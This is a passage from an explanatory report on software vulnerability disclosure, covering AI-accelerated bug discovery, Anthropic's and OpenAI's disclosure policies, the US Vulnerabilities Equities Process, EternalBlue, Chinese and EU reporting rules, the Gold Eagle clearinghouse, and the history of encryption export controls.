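At RAND's rate, cutting the window from 90 to 30 days lowers the risk of rediscovery by about one percentage point, which is a poor reason to publish an unpatched flaw. At the hypothetical rate, the risk falls by 26 points, but users still gain only if the vendor releases the patch within 30 days. Otherwise, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker who had not already found it.

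The assumption that second discoveries are spread evenly over time is doubtful. In the Android data that Herr and colleagues used, about 20% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, but only slightly more did within 120 days. Perhaps several people look in the same place at once when a new tool or a new piece of code appears. If so, the formula understates the danger in the first weeks, which supports shorter waits before publication.

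### Anthropic's change to 30 days

In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic said that the 90-day window assumed people fix flaws at human speed and a second finder was unlikely to turn up within a few months. It said neither assumption still holds, because models can now help write the repair and a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic said it was already seeing more rediscovery but did not publish a rate, so nobody outside the company can say which row of the table is closest.

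The best public example is a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language that many websites run on. The security firm Calif found it using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, according to Zorz. Lbath and colleagues write that three parties in all reported the first flaw within six weeks.

Attackers may also have known about the flaws before they were disclosed in October 2026. Syed and Khan (2026) report in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that Amazon's cloud division had already seen attempts to exploit them. It was unclear whether the attempts succeeded on real systems, and there is no evidence that the attackers used AI. One case can't show how often this happens, especially a case that drew attention because so many people found the same flaws. But we would expect more such cases if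 Anthropic is right.

For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. After a patch is released, it will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. The seven-day limit for flaws under active attack will not change.

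The new limits have several exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Reports already in progress on 1 January keep their old deadlines. The limits also do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that checks the code of open-source projects that sign up.

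The new numbers have precedents in CERT/CC's 45 days and the 30 days in Christey and Wysopal's withdrawn draft. Anthropic's record is closer to that draft's flexibility than to Project Zero's strictness. It disclosed that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws when its existing 90-day deadline passed, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Waiting was probably better for users than publishing unpatched flaws, but a vendor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's dates are negotiable.

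Anthropic's claim about faster repairs has less support than its claim about rediscovery. The median repair time for the Zero Day Initiative's flaws has not fallen. It was 148 days in the most recent few weeks of data, though Lbath and colleagues based that figure on only 28 cases. The developers of Google's Chrome browser are much faster. In 2026 they took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. A large company with a full-time security team can evidently meet a 30-day deadline.

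### OpenAI's policy and the question of who hears first

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publishing a flaw. A security engineer checks each finding before the company sends it to the vendor, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. The policy allows it to publish without consent in several situations, such as when attackers are using the flaw, or when the vendor does not answer or does not work diligently enough on the repair.

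OpenAI's approach is more flexible than Anthropic's rule, and easier on an honest maintainer who needs four months to fix a flaw. But OpenAI has to judge what counts as diligent, and a vendor that sends polite updates could probably delay a fix for a long time. Google abandoned a similar approach after a decade of slow repairs.

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its two months of work on the PHP flaws. As Zorz describes it, maintainers, researchers and technical partners first confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around the fix. In the second stage, the organisations best placed to protect others get an early warning, so a hosting company might test a temporary defence while a security vendor writes a filter to block attacks. Government agencies join in the third stage, and maintainers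 tell more distributors and operators in the fourth. In the fifth, after the patch comes out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps people install it.

OpenAI would choose the early recipients by their role in protecting others, how much time they need to act, and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers would have the final say. The plan could protect millions of websites before attackers learn of a flaw, but many people would know about the flaw while most users did not. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports this way because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how to weigh early warning against the risk of leaks, and how long disclosure windows should be.

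The programmer Jeff Kaufman has written about a clash between two disclosure cultures, coordinated disclosure and an approach common among Linux developers. Many of these developers prefer to fix a security flaw in public straight away, like any other bug, and avoid drawing attention to how an attacker could use it. AI models cause problems for both approaches, because the long secrecy in coordinated disclosure depends on nobody else finding the flaw, and quiet fixes depend on attackers not studying every code change. According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model wrote exploits for browser flaws within hours, starting from the public patches.

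Linux maintainers have now asked people to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public. This position is stricter than Anthropic's because it allows no delay before disclosure. It suits a project that can publish a fix quickly, but the makers of phones, routers and other devices that run Linux still have to pass the fix on to their customers.

### The maintainers' workload

Project Zero designed its deadline for companies that could hire more engineers if bad publicity gave them reason to. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who can't find more hours to meet a deadline. They complain that AI companies are sending them more reports than they can handle, and a shorter deadline makes this worse.

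The companies acknowledge the problem. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI announced a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software and wrote that many maintainers had to sort through more reports "with the same limited time and resources". Its partner, the security firm Trail of Bits, reported in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that its engineers had found hundreds of bugs, filed 51 reports and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week.

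People used to complain mainly that AI bug reports were rubbish. In 2025 the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found most of them invalid. Lbath and colleagues write that by 2026 he was describing a high volume of good reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. Good reports can be more work than bad ones, because someone has to write, test and release a fix for each.

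Many of these repairs have not happened. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 506 of the 2,118 flaws reported through Patch the Planet (24%). They had also fixed 464 of 1,871 reports from Anthropic that an outside firm had reviewed (25%), and 165 of 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly (5%). Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, sent only 87 carefully chosen reports, and developers fixed 82 of them (94%).

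The number of reports may not be the only reason for the gap, because the programmes covered different software and flaws of different severity, and some of the reports were recent. Syzbot, an automated tool, had a similar fix rate, 26% within 90 days, before anyone used language models this way. But unless maintainers get much faster, many serious flaws will still have no patch when a 30-day deadline expires. The evidence on attacks suggests that publishing those flaws will hurt users.

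Anthropic says it will send a patch or a temporary defence with each report where it can, and agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also offers maintainers free use of its models. The agreed pace helps maintainers but partly offsets the shorter window, because a flaw has no deadline while it waits in Anthropic's queue. If it waits two months, another model can find it in the meantime.

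Melissa Hathaway, who advised Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama on cybersecurity, thinks new deadlines are not enough. In an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, she calls for urgent action and blames companies that for decades sold software quickly and secured it poorly. She wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate repairs nationally and internationally, and to invest in tools that repair flaws automatically before attackers exploit them.

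One reader of Schneier's blog complained that the article did not explain why it gave 12 to 24 months to do this. Another said that blaming AI for making attacks easy excused the managers who had chosen to ship flawed products. Hathaway's emphasis on repair still fits the fix rates better than another argument about whether to wait 30 or 90 days. She also worries about old products that nobody supports any more, and a longer disclosure window will not produce patches for those.

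## Governments that keep flaws secret or ask to be told first

A publication deadline works only if the finder intends to publish. Spies, soldiers and police also look for flaws, and they may not want the vendor to hear about them, because an unpatched flaw lets them read a foreign ministry's email or open a suspect's phone. But their own citizens usually run the same software, so they are exposed too. Some governments also require companies to report flaws to them early, so that officials can warn people. Many researchers distrust both practices, partly because the NSA reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years before someone stole the agency's exploit for it.

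### The equities process

The US government has exploited flaws since at least the 1990s, but until 2010 its agencies had no common procedure for deciding which ones to disclose, according to OODA Loop, a security analysis site. The Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments tend to favour telling the vendor about a flaw, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are more likely to want to keep it secret. Officials call these competing interests "equities", which gave the Vulnerabilities Equities Process its name.

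In 2010 the US government wrote its first rules for disclosing flaws and classified them. Agencies did not follow the rules for three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Zetter that the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, but that the decisions never reached the White House's National Security Council (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

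The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone read fragments of a web server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this and said that the government had a process for such decisions that favoured disclosure.

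Later that month Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, explained how he thought about these decisions. He wrote that disclosure usually made sense because the United States depends on the internet at least as much as anyone else. But it could also cost the government intelligence about a terrorist attack, or the chance to discover even more dangerous flaws that enemies were using. There were "no hard and fast rules", he wrote, but he listed nine things he wanted to know when an agency asked to keep a flaw:

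- how widely important systems used the vulnerable product
- whether the flaw posed a significant risk if nobody patched it
- how much harm an enemy state or criminal group could do with it
- whether the government would notice someone else exploiting it
- how badly the government needed the intelligence
- whether it could get the intelligence another way
- whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it
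- how likely someone else was to find it
- whether anyone could patch it or reduce the danger

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, called Daniel's statement admirable in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2014). Daniel did not say how much weight each answer carried. He also left out the question of how likely the agency is to lose the exploit, which became important three years later.

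On 15 November 2017 the White House published a new charter for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The Washington Times (2017) noted that attackers had by then used stolen American hacking tools to carry out large attacks in the United States and abroad. The board that makes these decisions has members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, State, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Defense departments and the CIA. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, provides the board's secretariat. Nobody on the board represents software companies or the public.

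An agency that finds a zero-day sends the secretariat a description and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes. If it decides to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must review the decision a year later, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it. The board can also limit how agencies use a flaw, or warn only selected organisations.

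The charter groups the criteria under defence; intelligence and law enforcement; relations with industry; and relations with other countries. It favours disclosure unless an agency can show a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounties, doubts that the board can judge the risk reliably. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggled to do so, because other companies build its code into medical devices and bank machines without its knowledge.

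Agencies do not have to submit a flaw for the board's review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. They only have to report it to the board's chair and tell the other members how many such flaws there are. Zetter explains that a seller would want such an agreement if it planned to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the board has no say over some of the flaws that the most people know about.

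In 2016, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of a tool and not the technical details. If agencies can avoid review this way, they have a reason not to find out how their tools work. Healey argued in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the FBI should have told Apple.

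It is hard to tell from the published figures how many flaws the government keeps. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The next year, Healey told the DEF CON conference that the agency probably held only dozens of flaws, though most of his audience had guessed hundreds or more, according to Fortune (2016). The first official count appeared in ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new to the board and 10 had been considered in earlier years. ODNI could not say how many vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

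ODNI also left out how many flaws the board had kept. If the NSA's 91% applied to the 29 new ones, the board would have kept about three that year. That seems few for several large hacking agencies, so either the share has changed or the agencies get many of their flaws in ways that avoid the board. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the page, told Zetter that the public still does not know how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them.

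The process sometimes clearly benefits users. In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a severe Windows flaw that the NSA had reported, and OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* describes the praise the agency received for putting defence first. But only the duty to report to Congress is set in law. A president can change the rest of the process, as long as the administration notifies the congressional intelligence committees.

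### What states pay for exploits

Governments also buy flaws from outsiders. In 2007 Charlie Miller, who later campaigned against giving vendors free bug reports, described selling a Linux exploit to a US government agency for $50,000. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA budgeted $25.1 million for covert purchases of vulnerabilities in 2013. The agency had also subscribed to the services of Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments.

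An exploit loses much of its value once the vendor releases a patch. Buyers therefore often pay in instalments that stop if the flaw becomes public, so the seller loses money if anyone fixes it early.

Bounties can rarely match the brokers' advertised prices. In 2015, two years after Microsoft's $100,000 offer, the broker Zerodium announced that it had paid $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2019 it was offering up to $2.5 million for a similar attack on Android phones. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it sells only to Russian government and private customers, offered up to $20 million in 2023. The offers are advertised maximums, and nobody outside the trade knows how often brokers pay them.

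Non-disclosure agreements do not always keep an exploit secret. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor that made hacking tools for the American and allied governments, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. He had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit that took control of Windows computers through SMB, the service they use to share files and printers. An attacker only had to send a computer specially made packets. Nobody had to open an attachment or click a link, so a worm could use the exploit to spread by itself.

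The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former officials called the intelligence it brought in exceptional, and said colleagues had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. The NSA has not published its own account, so outsiders cannot compare the intelligence it gained with the harm that followed.

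In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, starting with exploits for firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network. Healey concluded that the NSA should almost certainly have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about the flaws in their products. In January 2017 the group offered a set of Windows tools for sale. Microsoft cancelled its monthly patches in February, then fixed the SMB flaw on 14 March without saying who had reported it. The Post reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, but the date of the warning is not public.

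On 14 April the Shadow Brokers gave EternalBlue away. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry began using it to spread, encrypting people's files and demanding $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. Within days it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before it attacked. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

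NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there through company networks. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

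The NSA's exploits caused only part of that damage. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. WannaCry relied much more heavily on EternalBlue, so it better shows how much damage the leak caused.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to someone stealing the US military's Tomahawk missiles, and said governments should report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had reason to play down its own part, because the flaw was in its product and in March it had given the patch for the old Windows XP only to customers who paid for extended support. It released that patch to everyone once WannaCry was spreading.

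Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, replied that the worms had hit people who had not installed an available patch. The patch had been out for 59 days when WannaCry appeared and 105 days when NotPetya did. Many people had ignored it, as many had ignored the patch for the flaw Code Red used. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, attackers could have studied the patch then and written their own worm.

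But the attackers would have had to write their own exploit, whereas the Shadow Brokers gave them a tested one. A patch released in 2012 would also have reached many more machines by 2017, if only because people replace old computers. Ledgett is right that disclosure would not have prevented every attack, but five years of secrecy may still have done harm.

A better argument for keeping some flaws secret concerns what a spy agency would lose by disclosing them all. Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the 2017 charter, wrote that the government might need some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Other states would go on collecting exploits whatever the United States did. If the agency held only a few flaws and few other people were likely to find them, its silence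 might do users little harm.

This becomes less convincing as the years pass. At the yearly rediscovery rates researchers published in 2017, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% to 67%. An enemy may also learn about a flaw by observing an attack that uses it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group was using a version of an NSA tool by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tool from an attack it had observed. The group also used a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2017, in the same update that fixed the flaw EternalBlue used.

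An agency could reasonably use a flaw for one urgent operation and then report it, which was one of Daniel's nine suggestions. It is much harder to defend keeping an attack secret for five years when it could spread by itself to most of the world's Windows computers. Within a week of WannaCry, senators introduced a bill to put the equities process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

### Compulsory reporting in China and Europe

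Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no patch exists. Under the same rules, researchers may tell the vendor about a flaw, but they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor or release tools made for exploiting a flaw.

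In a 2023 Atlantic Council paper, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports move from the ministry's database to other government bodies, including one belonging to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' greater use of zero-days probably reflected the new rules. The timing fits that explanation, but Microsoft could see only the attacks, not where the attackers had learned of the flaws.

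The first public test came within three months, when Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to its volunteer maintainers on 24 November 2021. Log4j is a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to record events. If an attacker could get a program to record a certain line of text, the program would fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw became public on 9 December, and the internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks dating back to 1 December.

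Chen had followed the practice of coordinated disclosure. But on 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was. Alibaba did not make Log4j, and the rules only encourage finders other than the maker to report to the ministry, so the ministry seems to have penalised the company for something the 48-hour duty did not cover. Other Chinese companies could conclude that it was safer to tell the government as well as the maintainer.

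The European Union chose a narrower duty in its Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must give more information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national emergency response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for this duty and December 2027 for most of its other requirements.

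In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter asking it to change the reporting rule. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live database of unpatched flaws, which spies might use and criminals might steal. They also feared that the rule would disrupt cooperation between vendors and researchers. The signatories wanted companies to report flaws only after a fix was available, and they wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

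The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline and the European Commission's original limit to flaws under active attack. It also addressed some of the critics' concerns by not counting a researcher's good-faith test as an attack and by letting a national team delay passing on a report if sharing it would be too dangerous.

The European rule is considerably safer than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. A quick warning about such a flaw may protect other victims. But a flaw that one spy agency is using quietly against a few targets can do far more damage if a second agency or a criminal gang learns of it. The first notice does not have to include an exploit or a technical explanation, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

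### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, which also dealt with access to advanced AI models. Companies and researchers do not have to send it anything. Its job is to collect reports of flaws, check them, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and help people patch them. It also looks for flaws itself. A senior official said it would use closed AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos to do this, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

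The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with help from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The White House's announcement (2026) did not mention the NSA, but the law firm Steptoe lists the NSA's director among the clearinghouse's six members under the executive order. The others are the National Cyber Director and the heads of the Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security and CISA.

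The clearinghouse receives reports through VINCE, a web platform that CERT/CC already used to coordinate disclosure. Anyone can submit one, anonymously if they wish. The organisation that runs CERT/CC said that VINCE would use automation and AI to rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure (Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). The clearinghouse's members include the head of a spy agency, and it now shares a platform with CERT/CC, which spent decades persuading researchers to trust it with secrets.

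A month after the launch, the government had said very little about what Gold Eagle had done. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and the site warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. She also thought the Treasury lacked the experience and relationships for the job. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, said the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. But if OODA Loop is right that the Treasury tends to favour disclosure, having the Treasury in the lead may reassure researchers a little.

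The Internet Governance Project (2026) argued in June for leaving disclosure to the AI industry and existing voluntary norms. It worried that a state-run clearinghouse would encourage national security groupthink and let officials see into companies' models. By August several private clearinghouses already existed, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, still thought the government could usefully tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials, unlike volunteer maintainers, know which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

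In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, who could steal from one database instead of a thousand organisations. The experts who signed the European letter had feared the same thing. She wrote that finding flaws had never been the bottleneck, and she would judge the project by how quickly people fix them. She wanted the government to record repair times from the start so that it could measure any improvement.

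It is unclear whether the government could keep a flaw secret after someone reports it to Gold Eagle. Zetter describes the equities process as covering flaws that the government, its contractors or its foreign partners discover, so a report from an independent researcher does not clearly fall under it. But if Gold Eagle's own engineers use Mythos to find a flaw, the government has discovered it, and the board could in principle vote to keep it secret. CISA promised in its 2020 directive not to submit the reports it received under that directive to the equities process, but the White House made no such promise when it announced Gold Eagle.

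An agency that sees a report could exploit the flaw while the maintainer is still working on a patch, which may be a bigger risk than the board's vote. Early access would be of little use if the patch took a week, but many open-source flaws now go unpatched for months. The administration could deal with much of this risk by publishing a rule that nobody may use Gold Eagle's reports for spying or attacks, as the European letter's signatories wanted for the EU's database, though researchers would still have to trust the NSA to comply.

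The NSA has its own access to Mythos, according to several press reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the story (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set up the model (Paganini, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, 2026).

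Some of the reported work is defensive. A US official said Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). In August the New York Times reported that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally to test US military networks and to look for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian systems. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) summarises that report and quotes a former senior official who said giving up Mythos would amount to unilateral disarmament. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

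If the NSA uses Anthropic's model to find flaws in software that Americans also use, the equities board may have far more cases than it can handle. The board disclosed 39 flaws in all of fiscal 2023, and several agencies have five days to comment on each new case. The NSA would also find it harder to argue that others are unlikely to discover a flaw, because Anthropic has given other organisations the same model and rival companies are building similar ones.

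## Export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Spy agencies can read foreign messages by exploiting unpatched flaws or weak encryption. Until 2000 the US government tried to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands by treating it as a weapon and requiring a licence to export it. In 2013 the United States and 40 other countries agreed to control exports of tools related to "intrusion software", hoping to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The wording also covered much ordinary security research, and researchers needed four years to get it changed.

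### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, and a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial encryption only if the key was 40 bits long, with some exceptions for banks and American subsidiaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Keys this short were weak even then. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, mostly using idle computers.

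Stronger encryption products were on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Companies could not challenge this classification in court, and the State Department did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their messages. Speaking for the Commerce Department, Reinsch (1996) told senators in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that the government also had to consider business and privacy. Software companies replied that strong encryption was increasingly available abroad, and that it was impractical to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

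The best-known target of these rules was Philip Zimmermann, who wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program. He released it in 1991 because he feared that Congress would force manufacturers to build in government access to encrypted messages. Someone posted it on Usenet, an internet discussion network, and it spread abroad. Zimmermann told the Los Angeles Times that other people had put PGP on the internet (*Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*).

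The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. He wrote in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that officers stopped him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without his lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and gave no reason. His lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested in *News Release* that they might have feared losing in court, since a judge could have ruled that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal.

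MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. The press had asked the State Department beforehand whether the book needed a licence and never got an answer. The department had already let people export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had code printed in the back. But when the engineer Philip Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, officials classed the disk as a munition.

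### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, for instructions written in English, and for his academic paper, though it later changed its mind about the paper. Snuffle was partly a political joke about export rules that restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-length output. In fewer than four printed pages of code, Bernstein showed how to build encryption out of a hash function.

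Bernstein sued the U.S. government in February 1995 over its export controls on encryption software. The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, could control a computer directly, so officials could regulate what it did without restricting ideas. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed. They found that cryptographers used code to explain their work to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. If "one drop of 'direct functionality'" were enough to remove free-speech protection, they wrote, the government could one day censor spoken commands to a computer.

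The judges also objected to how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and nobody could appeal to a court. They were supposed to decide within 90 days, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred an application to the president. The judges cited the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which found that companies had good reason to keep their complaints private because they depended on the officials who granted licences.

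The appeals court ruling in Bernstein, often cited as establishing that code is speech, lasted less than five months. The court withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules before it could do so, and in 2003 a judge decided that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). In April 2000, another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code. A court in New York accepted this in 2001 but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program could do. A researcher who publishes an exploit can therefore claim free-speech protection but cannot be sure of winning.

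In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which allowed 56-bit exports if the manufacturer promised to develop "key recovery", a way for a third party to keep a spare key. Companies and privacy groups disliked this requirement, and in 1998 the government dropped it for 56-bit products. Gilmore's *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) reproduces the list in which the National Research Council had recommended relaxing the controls gradually while keeping some of them.

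In January 2000 the U.S. government removed most of its limits on encryption exports. Under the rules in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Most open-source programmers could skip the review if they sent the government a copy of their code or its web address. Bernstein and Zimmermann had made the old rules look unreasonable, but the computer industry's years of lobbying to sell stronger products abroad probably mattered more.

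### Weak encryption in 2015

The export rules caused security problems long after the government relaxed them. Web browsers and servers protect their traffic with a protocol called TLS, the successor to SSL. In the 1990s, the designers included deliberately weak "export" options so that American companies could sell the same software abroad. Modern browsers no longer requested these options, but many servers still accepted them in 2015.

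On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser asks a website for normal encryption, an attacker sitting between the two changes the request to export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which is weak for a type of key that relies on a number being hard to factor. The browser should reject the key because it never asked for it, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker could break the key with about $100 of computing and then impersonate the website, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016).

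Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were initially at risk. Within a week the share had fallen to 6.5%, perhaps because a few large hosting companies changed many machines at once. Among the million most popular websites, it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. The NSA's own website also accepted the weak keys.

The Logjam attack followed that May. It exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so it did not need a bug in the browser. The server signed the weak number it sent but not the name of the encryption option it belonged to, so a browser could not tell that an attacker had switched the options. Breaking each connection from scratch would have taken too long, but most of the computation depended only on a prime number that many servers shared. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week of computing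 on each of the two most common primes, after which they could break a single connection in about 70 seconds. The attack worked against 8.4% of the most popular sites that used encryption.

In 2016 researchers found a third attack, DROWN, which exploited a 1995 version of SSL. That version's export option sent all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. One in three encrypted web servers was vulnerable, including many that used modern encryption but shared a key with an older service.

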